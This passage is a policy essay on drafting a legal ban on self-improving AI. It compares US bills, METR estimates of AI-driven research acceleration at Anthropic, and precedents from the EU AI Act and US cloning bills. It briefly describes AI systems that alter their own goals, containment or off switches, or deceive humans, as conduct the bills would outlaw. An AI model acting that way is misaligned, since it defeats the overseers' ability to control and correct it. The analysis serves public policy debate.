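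These results do help the campaigners, because they show that many people who tell pollsters they oppose part of the AI industry will also vote against it, despite the industry's spending. Ballot measures avoid two obstacles that stop bills in Congress, because no committee chair can block them and no member has to fear losing a seat over them. Most voters had to answer a simple question about something they could picture.

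But it would be much harder to win support for a ban on self-improvement. Opponents of data centres talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which affect people nearby, and many of them may have no view on how labs train their models. A town that refuses a data centre also gives up very little, because the company builds it somewhere else and residents can go on using ChatGPT. A ban on self-improvement could slow improvements to the products themselves, and supporters would have to answer the argument that China would take the lead, which hardly matters in a dispute over a building site.

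The towns weren't a random sample either. People tend to organise a ballot measure where a company has proposed a data centre and many residents are angry about it, so victories there don't show how the rest of the country would vote. The measures also varied in strictness, so they can't all count as wins for a flat ban.

The United States has no binding national referendum, but about half the states, including California, let citizens put a law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. Campaigners could try this with a ban on self-improving AI if the legislature rejected McNerney's bill. A yes-or-no measure would resemble a stand-alone poll question, the format in which bans get the most support. The 60% or more who support bans when asked about them alone would then be a better guide to the result than the 21% who chose a ban over mandatory standards in June.

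AI companies could respond by putting a milder measure on the same ballot. In late 2025, when Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, was already proposing a California initiative on children's safety, OpenAI filed a less strict one, and the two merged their proposals in January 2026. If a lab filed a measure to license automated research, voters would have to choose between a ban and regulation.

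## Writing the ban into legal text

Campaigners expect the text of a ban, whether it is a skinny bill or a ballot measure, to mean in court roughly what the slogan means to a voter. The sample ban forbids anyone to use an AI system "to design, train or improve another AI system". In the first case, a prosecutor would have to show that what the accused used counts as an AI system and that what they did with it counts as improving another one. This wording doesn't specify whether it matters that an engineer was in charge, whether the accused had to know what the system was doing, who rules on doubtful cases or what the punishment is. Judges will answer any of these questions the drafter leaves open, probably long after the labs needed the answers.

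Two federal proposals from September 2026 answer most of these questions, and they do so very differently.

### How the two federal bills reach self-improvement

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar bill now numbered S. 5493, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. The bill relies instead on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing,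 funding or deploying a system with any of these six characteristics.

The bill also bans superintelligence itself, and its definition seems to have changed before introduction. The early summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Cappelletti, the introduced bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Dropping "match" could make a big difference. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reports. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman to show that Astra matched human performance, but would have needed much more evidence to show that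 Astra exceeded it.

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw models that "recursively self-improve" and models that alter their main goals, containment or off switches "on their own". Both kinds would stay illegal until the government has safeguards in place and an agency has approved the work. This description comes from Stan, who relied on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, and the bill's wording may be more precise.

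The Sanders–Casar bill regulates AI systems by their capabilities, while Khanna's regulates them by what they actually do. If a lab had a model that could run its whole research programme but used it only to answer customers' questions, the model would be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill and legal under Khanna's. The lab could put the model to work on research in an afternoon, and an inspector might not notice for months, which is a reason to restrict capabilities even though it seems harsh on a lab that is behaving well.

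### Who is bound

The sample ban applies to everyone, even a student with a small neural network. The Sanders–Casar bill also applies to any person, and it forbids more acts than the sample ban does. "Deploy" includes internal use, so a lab could not avoid the ban by using its best research agent only in-house. "Possess" could reach a university that has downloaded a capable model. "Fund" could reach investors, and lawyers would soon argue over whether a pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic is funding a banned system.

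Khanna would create an agency focused on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. That spares students and universities, but it leaves out Meta and any new lab. A threshold based on training compute avoids naming companies. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Secretary of Energy could replace that definition only with Congress's approval, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. Developers can work out whether a planned training run will cross that threshold, but the compute used to train a model doesn't show whether people or AI agents designed it.

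Becker's California bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). This targets acceleration more directly, but somebody would have to rank the labs by speed, and the sixth-fastest lab could be almost as fast as the fifth.

### What counts as improving, and how much a person has to do

Agents might improve an AI system by raising its test scores, halving the cost of running it, or training it to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. Read literally, the sample ban forbids all three. Most supporters would want to allow the refusal training, which is why Ban RSI's organisers propose an exemption for safety research that doesn't make AI more powerful. A drafter who limits "improve" to test scores would leave a way to speed up research, because a lab that halves its running costs can run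 twice as many research agents for the same money.

The drafter also has to decide how much human involvement takes the work outside the ban. If the ban covers only research that AI does with no human involvement, a lab could comply by having a manager click "approve" once a month. Khanna's summary may have this weakness, since "on their own" suggests that a human decision would make a difference, at least where a model changes its objectives or controls.

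Another option is to require a person to review each change. If an agent tried 300 changes to a training method overnight and an engineer needed ten minutes to understand each one, reviewing one night's work would take 50 hours. The lab would have to slow its agents down, hire many more engineers or let the reviews become a formality. If the law set no standard for the quality of reviews, most labs would presumably choose the last.

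The law could instead set a maximum share of the work. Becker's bill takes a similar approach, limiting the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, with the state's emergency services office adjusting the caps every quarter. Computing power is easier to count than ideas or lines of code, but the lab would still have to label each job on its machines. A test of a new training method might count as self-improvement, product development, or both, and the lab would have a strong incentive to pick the label that kept it under the cap.

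The phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" in the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't mention human involvement, so a system that makes researchers ten times faster has the forbidden capacity even if they approve everything it does. This wording is stricter than a rule requiring human approval, and it gives labs no reason to stage fake reviews.

### Knowledge, decisions and penalties

If the law punished only people who knowingly built a model that can do AI research, managers whose lab built one without testing for that ability would go unpunished, and other labs would learn to skip the test. Under a recklessness standard, a manager who knew of a substantial risk that the model had this ability and went ahead anyway would be guilty. Under strict liability, the lab would be responsible whatever its managers knew.

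The Sanders–Casar bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which Reason counts among the bill's faults. Recklessness is still probably the better standard, because it doesn't reward labs for not testing. But it works badly with unclear definitions, because an engineer can't easily judge the risk that a model will "greatly accelerate" research without knowing how much acceleration qualifies.

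Khanna's bill would punish people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system and employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. These acts are much easier to define, since an engineer usually knows whether logging is on. IT之家's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, adds that the bill would introduce a strict liability standard. That standard presumably concerns compensation for harm rather than prison, and would fit another of Khanna's proposals, that AI companies should carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

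Somebody also has to decide doubtful cases. Under the sample ban, a prosecutor and then a jury would do so. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and would need its final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. Khanna's agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report directly to it. The auditors would help because even a perfectly clear rule on human involvement is useless if nobody outside the lab knows who or what made each change.

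Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to dissolve. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would instead fine violators at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. At that minimum, a year of violation would cost $365 million, which a large AI company might decide to pay.

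A harsh penalty can also weaken a vague ban. American courts apply the rule of lenity, reading a truly ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. A judge deciding between a wide and a narrow meaning of "automate" would have a reason to choose the narrow one, and a stronger reason when a conviction could bring 20 years in prison.

### Six activities under three texts

The differences are easier to see when the three texts are applied to the same work. These six activities run from routine engineering to full self-improvement:

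1. **Automated tuning.** A program tries hundreds of training settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each mistake, and keeps the best combination.
2. **A coding tool.** An engineer at an AI lab accepts a bug fix that an AI tool suggests for the training software.
3. **AI-made training data.** A model writes a million worked maths problems, and the lab trains its next model on them.
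4. **AI grading.** One model scores another's answers, and the second model learns to give answers that score well.
5. **Agents under review.** AI agents propose changes to the training method and test them, and researchers decide which ones to keep.
6. **Agents alone.** AI agents plan, run and check the training of their own successor, and no person approves any of the steps.

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. For the Sanders–Casar bill, it covers only the ban on precursor traits, and for Khanna's bill, only the ban on self-improving models.

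| Activity | One-sentence ban | Sanders–Casar bill | Khanna's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tuning | Forbidden if the tuning program counts as AI | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A coding tool | Forbidden | Depends on the model behind the tool | Probably allowed |
| AI-made training data | Forbidden | Depends on the model that writes the data | Unclear |
| AI grading | Forbidden | Depends on the model that gives the grades | Unclear |
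| Agents under review | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear |
| Agents alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden until the agency approves |

All three texts clearly forbid only the last activity, which no Claude model had yet managed by June.

The one-sentence ban is the clearest. Its only doubtful case is tuning programs. Some just try settings at random, which few people would call AI, while others use a trained model to guess which settings to try next. But the ban treats the bug fix and the unsupervised agents as the same offence.

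Most entries in the Sanders–Casar column depend on which model the lab is using, because the bill regulates systems rather than activities. A coding tool would be legal if it ran on a weak model and illegal if it ran on one that can greatly accelerate research, even if both versions produced the same bug fix. The more capable model would itself be illegal, even if a bakery used it to write menus.

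Khanna's column has the most doubtful entries, all because of the word "recursively". If a lab uses Version 5 to write training data for Version 6, and then Version 6 to write data for Version 7, each model helps build the next, which could count as recursive. But people run every stage, and "models that recursively self-improve" could mean only models that do this by themselves. The bill's full text might settle this with a definition.

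Both federal bills would restrict the leading labs more than the table suggests. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause all advanced AI development until the new department had issued its rules, so during the pause it wouldn't matter much which activities count as self-improvement. Under Khanna's bill, a lab would need a licence to train a frontier model even if humans did all the research.

### How close Anthropic is to "greatly accelerate"

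The fifth activity matters most for the Sanders–Casar bill because it is closest to what leading labs now do. Whether the bill forbids it depends on how much faster research must become to count as "great" acceleration. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment by a small team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, between August and October. The team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had become about twice as fast. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted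 for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

"About twice" is a very rough estimate. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other labs. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier real-world work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

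If "greatly accelerate" means at least doubling the pace of progress, the prosecutor in a criminal trial would have to prove a doubling beyond reasonable doubt. The defence would point out that one reasonable method gives an increase of only 1.1 times and another 1.4 times, and the jury should acquit. In a civil case, the department would only have to show that a doubling was more likely than not, and its chances of winning would be about even. A threshold of 1.5 times would give the department a good chance in a civil case, but probably still not enough for a criminal conviction.

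Anthropic's safety policy already contains wording that a drafter could borrow. It defines dramatic acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, concludes that Anthropic seems to have reached this threshold already.

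The company was less definite in its public risk report in August, which described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, though it also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version. "Not yet 2" and "about 2" describe nearly the same progress, but under a statute that prohibits a factor of two, the difference could determine whether a lab's business is legal or leads to a prison sentence, and the lab itself would do the first calculation.

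METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A model can therefore cross an acceleration threshold without being very dangerous yet. Such a threshold can still be useful, since a warning is supposed to come early, but a 20-year sentence for crossing it becomes harder to defend.

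A legal definition would also have to specify the baseline for measuring pace. The Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working around twice as fast as a year earlier. If a statute used that comparison and Anthropic kept the same doubled pace for another year, its measured acceleration in late 2027 would be zero, and it would be in full compliance even though AI had made it twice as fast. Anthropic's own definition avoids this by comparing the present with the period before AI made much difference.

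### The same acceleration can be two-fold or ten-fold

It also matters whether the law measures the lab's progress or its researchers' output. Cotra explains that these differ so much because a model's overall capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods have to improve three times as fast, supplying three halves of the old total growth rate instead of one half. Cotra allows for a range of about two to three times.

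Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

speed of discovery = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times as much research work, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when a lab works faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports are often too high.

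So the same lab in the same month could be accelerating two-fold, three-fold or ten-fold, depending on whether the court looks at its models, methods or researchers. The Sanders–Casar bill refers to accelerating "the process" of research and development, which could mean any of these. A prosecutor would therefore use the ten-fold figure for researchers, and a defence lawyer would use the two-fold figure for models.

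Even a coding tool may pass a low threshold. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used it in several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result. If the result is right, the second activity in the table might be enough to make a model illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill.

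All these figures describe what happened at a company, while the bill refers to the capacity of a system. To convict, a court would have to work out how much of the acceleration one particular model was capable of causing. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An agency that looked only at public models might not notice an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only public data could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, a possibility that only Anthropic's unreleased models rule out.

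### Broad texts and narrow texts

Reason mainly objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that the leading labs have already built. It quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits, so if the sponsors are right about the models, the bill would make them illegal to own.

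The sponsors may be overstating what the models can do. "Automate the process" could mean automating all of it, from choosing the problem to judging the result, in which case a model that still needs a researcher to pick the best experiments wouldn't qualify. But the drafters would then need "greatly accelerate" to cover today's systems, and the measurements of that acceleration are doubtful. The trait of being able to deceive humans is even wider, because almost any good chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

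The bill's ban on possession applies to existing AI systems, while a pause only stops labs from building new ones. Sanders and Casar might reply that they intend to outlaw today's most powerful systems, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a lab might be allowed to keep a model after removing the forbidden capability. That could work for instructions on making a virus, but it is hard to see how a lab would remove a model's ability to speed up AI research and leave it able to write software.

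A narrow text avoids these results. It could forbid companies from letting AI systems train a successor without human approval of the plan, the data and the final model. Coding tools, AI-made data and grading would be legal. But so would nearly everything METR found at Anthropic, where researchers were still in charge while progress roughly doubled. If the danger is that AI makes research too fast for anyone to keep up, a rule that applies only once no humans are involved would take effect too late.

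This dilemma arises because AI took over research gradually. There is no obvious place to draw a line between the bug fix and the unsupervised agents, so a drafter who wants to stop somewhere in the middle needs a measurement. The measurement needs a threshold, which turns the flat ban into the lowest step of a set of graduated limits. Supporters of graduated limits have the same difficulty defining "self-improvement", but they can tolerate a bad definition more easily, because a lab that lands on the wrong side of it has to file a report or apply for a licence rather than see its managers go to prison.

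Ban RSI proposes freezing the permitted tools at today's level, which suggests a rule that needs less measurement. A law could name a date: "No large AI company may use, in AI research, any model whose training ended after 1 January 2027." An auditor would need the training records and the list of models in use, but wouldn't have to judge what "improve" or "accelerate" means. The bug fix would be legal only if the model used had finished training by that date. Labs could still run more copies of the old models or write better software around them, and a drafter would still have to define "AI research". But the law would stay fairly close to a sentence that voters can understand, and labs could keep using their current tools.

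### Vague words in other laws

Defenders of a broad ban can fairly answer that legislators have long used vague words and left courts and agencies to interpret them. In the United States, for example, the Sherman Act of 1890 declares every contract "in restraint of trade" illegal. Taken literally, that covers ordinary business, since a baker who agrees to sell all of today's bread to one hotel can't sell it to anyone else. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints. Two years later, in *Nash v. United States*, it rejected the argument that the Act was too vague for criminal cases. Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on judging a matter of degree the same way a jury later will.

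This is a strong precedent for the view that "greatly accelerate" can be workable. It gives less support to a flat ban, because the Court made the Sherman Act workable by adding the word "unreasonable", which turned a ban on "every contract" into a rule of degree. The Court took 21 years to do so, and an AI lab can train several generations of models while one case goes through the courts.

Courts do strike down some criminal laws for being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for defendants whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was, and they kept disagreeing. A definition based on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence might meet a similar objection, since nobody has seen a system become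 superintelligent. The Sanders–Casar bill is less vulnerable because it lists six traits, and a prosecutor could rely on one of them without proving where it might lead.

Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Other laws do this without much controversy. Police can arrest someone for owning a nuclear weapon before it is used, and the sponsors had such laws in mind when they chose their penalties. Prosecutors and defence lawyers in a nuclear case would rarely disagree about whether the object was a bomb, but an AI trial could be mostly about whether the system was one the law bans.

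An agency could answer many of these questions faster than a court, and in advance. If a lab has to submit its plans before it starts, as under the Sanders–Casar bill, its engineers can find out whether a project is legal without risking prison. Congress would have to give the agency this power explicitly. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they generally respect a law that gives the agency authority to define a term. A clause such as "the Department shall define by rule what greatly accelerates AI research" would therefore strengthen the ban more than adding another adjective to the statute. But it would also let a department run by opponents of the ban choose a very permissive definition.

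Congress could limit that discretion by putting worked examples in the statute. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 did this, illustrating many of its definitions with short stories about imaginary people called A and Z. A ban on self-improving AI could similarly list the six activities and state which ones are illegal. The ban would take up a page rather than a line, but voters could read it and know how it would affect the engineer with the coding tool.

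## How prohibitions are weakened before they become law

Worked examples would lengthen a ban on self-improving AI without weakening it. Most of what legislators add to a ban during negotiations does weaken it, because somebody wants to go on doing what the ban forbids. Negotiators can weaken a ban in six main ways while the law keeps its name:

- A narrower definition shrinks the forbidden activity.
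- A size threshold frees everyone below it.
- A carve-out frees a named user or purpose, such as the armed forces or safety research.
- A waiver lets an agency permit what the law forbids.
- A stricter knowledge requirement makes prosecutors prove what the accused knew.
- A delayed start or an expiry date limits how long the ban applies.

Some of these changes improve a ban. Few people want to prosecute a student for using a chatbot to debug a small neural network, and a size threshold prevents that. But changes that are each sensible can together leave very little of the ban.

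### One ban and six amendments

Suppose a legislator introduces this bill:

> No one may use an AI system to develop a more capable AI system.

AI labs and companies that sell coding tools would probably object first, since the bill outlaws an engineer's bug fix. They would ask to replace "develop" with "do most of the research for". Coding tools, AI-made training data and AI grading would then be legal as long as people did most of the research. The ban would still cover a lab whose agents run the whole research programme, but an inspector would have to measure the agents' share of the work, and a lab whose agents did 45% of it would be within the law.

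Universities and start-ups would ask for a size threshold, perhaps the $500 million in annual revenue that California uses in SB 53. This would weaken the ban little at first, because a few large companies do most of the work at the frontier. It could weaken the ban more later if a large lab paid a small, exempt firm to automate the research and then bought the resulting training method.

The Defense Department would want an exemption for national security, and safety researchers would want one for their own work. A lab with a military contract could then try to exempt much of its research by bringing it under the contract. The safety exemption would also be hard to police. For example, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and a good solution could also help a lab train the stronger model.

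Company lawyers would ask that the ban cover only people who break it "knowingly". The cloning ban that the House of Representatives passed in 2001 contained that word, according to a summary in the Center for Genetics and Society's *US Government Documents*. The word did little harm in the cloning ban, because a scientist can hardly clone a human embryo by accident. But a manager at an AI lab may not know whether agents did 45% or 55% of the research, and the amendment would give the manager a reason not to find out.

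Officials worried about China would ask for a waiver, so that an agency could approve projects with adequate safeguards. Khanna's planned bill has such a condition from the start. Finally, investors in a half-finished model would ask for a delayed start, and doubtful legislators would ask for an expiry date. The bill would now read:

> From 1 January 2029 until 31 December 2033, no company with annual revenue above $500 million may knowingly use an AI system to do most of the research for a more capable AI system, unless the work is for national defence or safety research or the Agency has approved it.

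After the six amendments, the bill is a five-year licensing scheme for a handful of companies, with two exemptions, though newspapers could still call it a ban. If each amendment permitted only a fifth of what was still forbidden, the final law would cover 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the activity originally banned.

The narrower definition would do more damage than the waiver. The waiver alone would turn the ban into a licensing scheme, but the ban would stay nearly as strict if the agency approved almost nothing. The narrower definition would weaken the ban whoever runs the agency, because it would legalise most of what labs do today.

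### Live facial recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is an example of this process. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal included a ban on police use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database of photographs while they are still nearby. The ban applied to public places and had three exceptions.

The European Parliament deleted all three. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 came close to a ban in a single plain sentence, prohibiting "the use of 'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces". Parliament also removed the words that had limited the ban to law enforcement, so it would have applied to shopping centres as well as to the police.

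The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition in public spaces, for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and catching wanted criminals. Members voted 335 to 235 to keep the ban without them (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). The ban covered only live recognition. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, pointed out that police could still search recorded footage after a serious crime if a judge agreed.

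Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. The Council wanted to let police use live recognition for any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years, and it left border areas out of its definition of a public space, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*.

Some governments wanted more than that. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, obtained minutes of the ambassadors' closed meetings. In November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs". A year later, France and six other countries asked for a longer list of crimes. The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. An official who was there recalled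 that negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, exhausted after negotiating all night.

Article 5 of the final Act brought back all three exceptions:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Law enforcement | Everyone | Law enforcement |
| Searches for people | Victims of crime, including missing children | No exception | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
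| Threats | Imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks | No exception | Imminent threats to life, and present or foreseeable terrorist attacks |
| Suspects | Crimes on the European arrest warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years | No exception | 16 listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent use | Police may ask for approval during or after use | No exception | Police must ask within 24 hours and delete the data if refused |

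Police can use the exceptions only if a national law allows it. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. Sweden has passed such a law, and since 1 July 2026 its police have been able to use live facial recognition with a permit from a prosecutor or court, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The European ban has become a licensing scheme, much like the imaginary ban on self-improving AI.

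The scheme is strict, at least on paper. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the overlapping conditions leave police very little room, and notes that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog are less confident because they consider the exceptions vague. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, from a coalition that campaigned for the ban, objects that the Act sets conditions for using the technology instead of forbidding it, which is true however strict the conditions are. People who wanted no risk of live identification as they walked through a city didn't get the protection Parliament had voted for.

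People may have even less protection from surveillance where a government cites national security. Maggiore and colleagues report that the Act then requires neither approval nor registration. Anton Ekker, a digital rights lawyer they interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. That protection depends on somebody finding out about the surveillance and going to court.

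### What Parliament got for its flat ban

However, the final text is stricter than the Commission's proposal in several ways. Its exceptions cover fewer crimes, require those crimes to carry a higher maximum sentence, and set a deadline for urgent requests. Parliament might have won less if it had started from the Commission's three exceptions, since the governments were pushing to widen them.

The flat ban also gave Parliament something to trade. A few weeks before the final talks, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that Parliament was considering limited live recognition in exchange for concessions elsewhere. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) observes that the final Act has more prohibitions than the Commission had proposed; the number rose from four to eight. Nobody can show that Parliament won the extra bans by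 accepting exceptions, but a demand can still be useful in negotiations even if it doesn't survive into the final text.

Some of the other bans were not weakened. Slides from the Council of the European Union on the original proposal list three "absolute" prohibitions separately from facial recognition: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, and social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. None of these gained an exception for the police, and negotiators extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies. The Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and Article 5 lists no exception to this ban.

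The European Parliament wanted to ban AI that reads people's emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final AI Act keeps the ban for workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety uses, but drops it for police and border guards. The wording was equally plain for all four, but governments protected their own activities, policing and border control. Whether a ban survived therefore probably depended more on who wanted the technology than on how simple the rule was.

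AI that predicts crime is an even closer parallel to self-improving AI. Parliament's text banned assessing people's risk of offending through profiling. Spain, which already used predictive policing and was chairing the Council's negotiations, had called predictive policing an important tool. The final Act bans these assessments only when they are based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, and it permits systems that support a human assessment based on facts. These changes took most of the technology outside the ban. A lab could similarly ask Congress, in the name of human oversight, to ban only research done "solely" by AI.

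Labs rely on automated research every day, and governments may want the military advantage it brings. A ban on self-improving AI would therefore face opposition like that to the ban on police facial recognition, whereas the ban on social scoring met little. It might be weakened less if legislators came to see automated research as a threat to their own security, which European governments never believed about facial recognition.

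### Human cloning in the United States

Supporters of a broad ban on human cloning refused to exempt medical research and ended up with no law. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In Gallup polls over the following years, about nine in ten Americans called cloning humans morally wrong. By 2001, members of both parties agreed that Congress should ban reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child.

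Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both reproductive cloning and research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for experiments but don't implant them. The biotechnology industry and many supporters of abortion rights wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* describes what happened in Congress.

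In 1998, Republican senators introduced a broad ban on human cloning and Democrats introduced a narrow one. A vote to end debate on the broad ban failed, 42 to 54. The biotechnology industry officially supported the narrow ban but made no effort to pass it once the broad one was blocked. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had co-sponsored the narrow bill, told colleagues that they didn't need to act the next day because cloning a human wasn't yet possible. An industry can therefore support a milder bill mainly to stop a stricter one. Ban campaigners should remember this if AI companies start supporting mandatory standards.

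The House passed the broad cloning ban twice and rejected a weaker version each time. *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet* reports that the ban passed by 265 votes to 162 on 31 July 2001, after members voted 249 to 178 against allowing cloning for medical research. In February 2003 the House passed it again by 241 to 155, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and $1 million per offence, according to Agres in *House passes anti-cloning measure*. Members first rejected a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning and expired after ten years. A flat ban can therefore survive an open vote on a carve-out and an expiry date.

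Supporters argued that the carve-out would make the ban unenforceable (Congressional Research Service, 2003). If laboratories may legally make cloned embryos, the only illegal step left is to implant one, which a doctor can do in a private clinic. The same argument applies to AI research. If agents may legally do all the work under human review, a lab can break the law by ending the review, and its computers will look the same from outside.

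The Senate never voted on either ban. Senator Sam Brownback, a Republican, led support for the broad version, while Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein proposed the narrow one. In the spring of 2002 each bill seemed to be a few votes short of a majority. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, offered a vote on the broad ban, followed by one on the narrow ban. Brownback objected because he feared that if his bill failed, its supporters would vote for the narrow one to get at least some restrictions, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*.

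Suppose, for illustration, that 45 senators preferred the broad ban, 45 preferred the narrow ban and ten wanted neither. The broad ban would lose by 45 to 55. Most of its supporters presumably disliked reproductive cloning enough to then vote for the narrow ban, which would need only six of them for a majority. The resulting law would explicitly approve research cloning, and Brownback preferred no law to that.

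He did try shorter bans. In late 2001 he and other Republicans attached a six-month moratorium to a railway pension bill, together with a plan to drill for oil in Alaska. Senators voted 94 to 1 against moving ahead with the proposal, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. The following June he wanted to add a cloning amendment to a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate, which kept out unrelated amendments, according to Russo's *Cloning ban delayed*. An expiry date didn't save the ban because the dispute was over research cloning, which even a short ban would have stopped.

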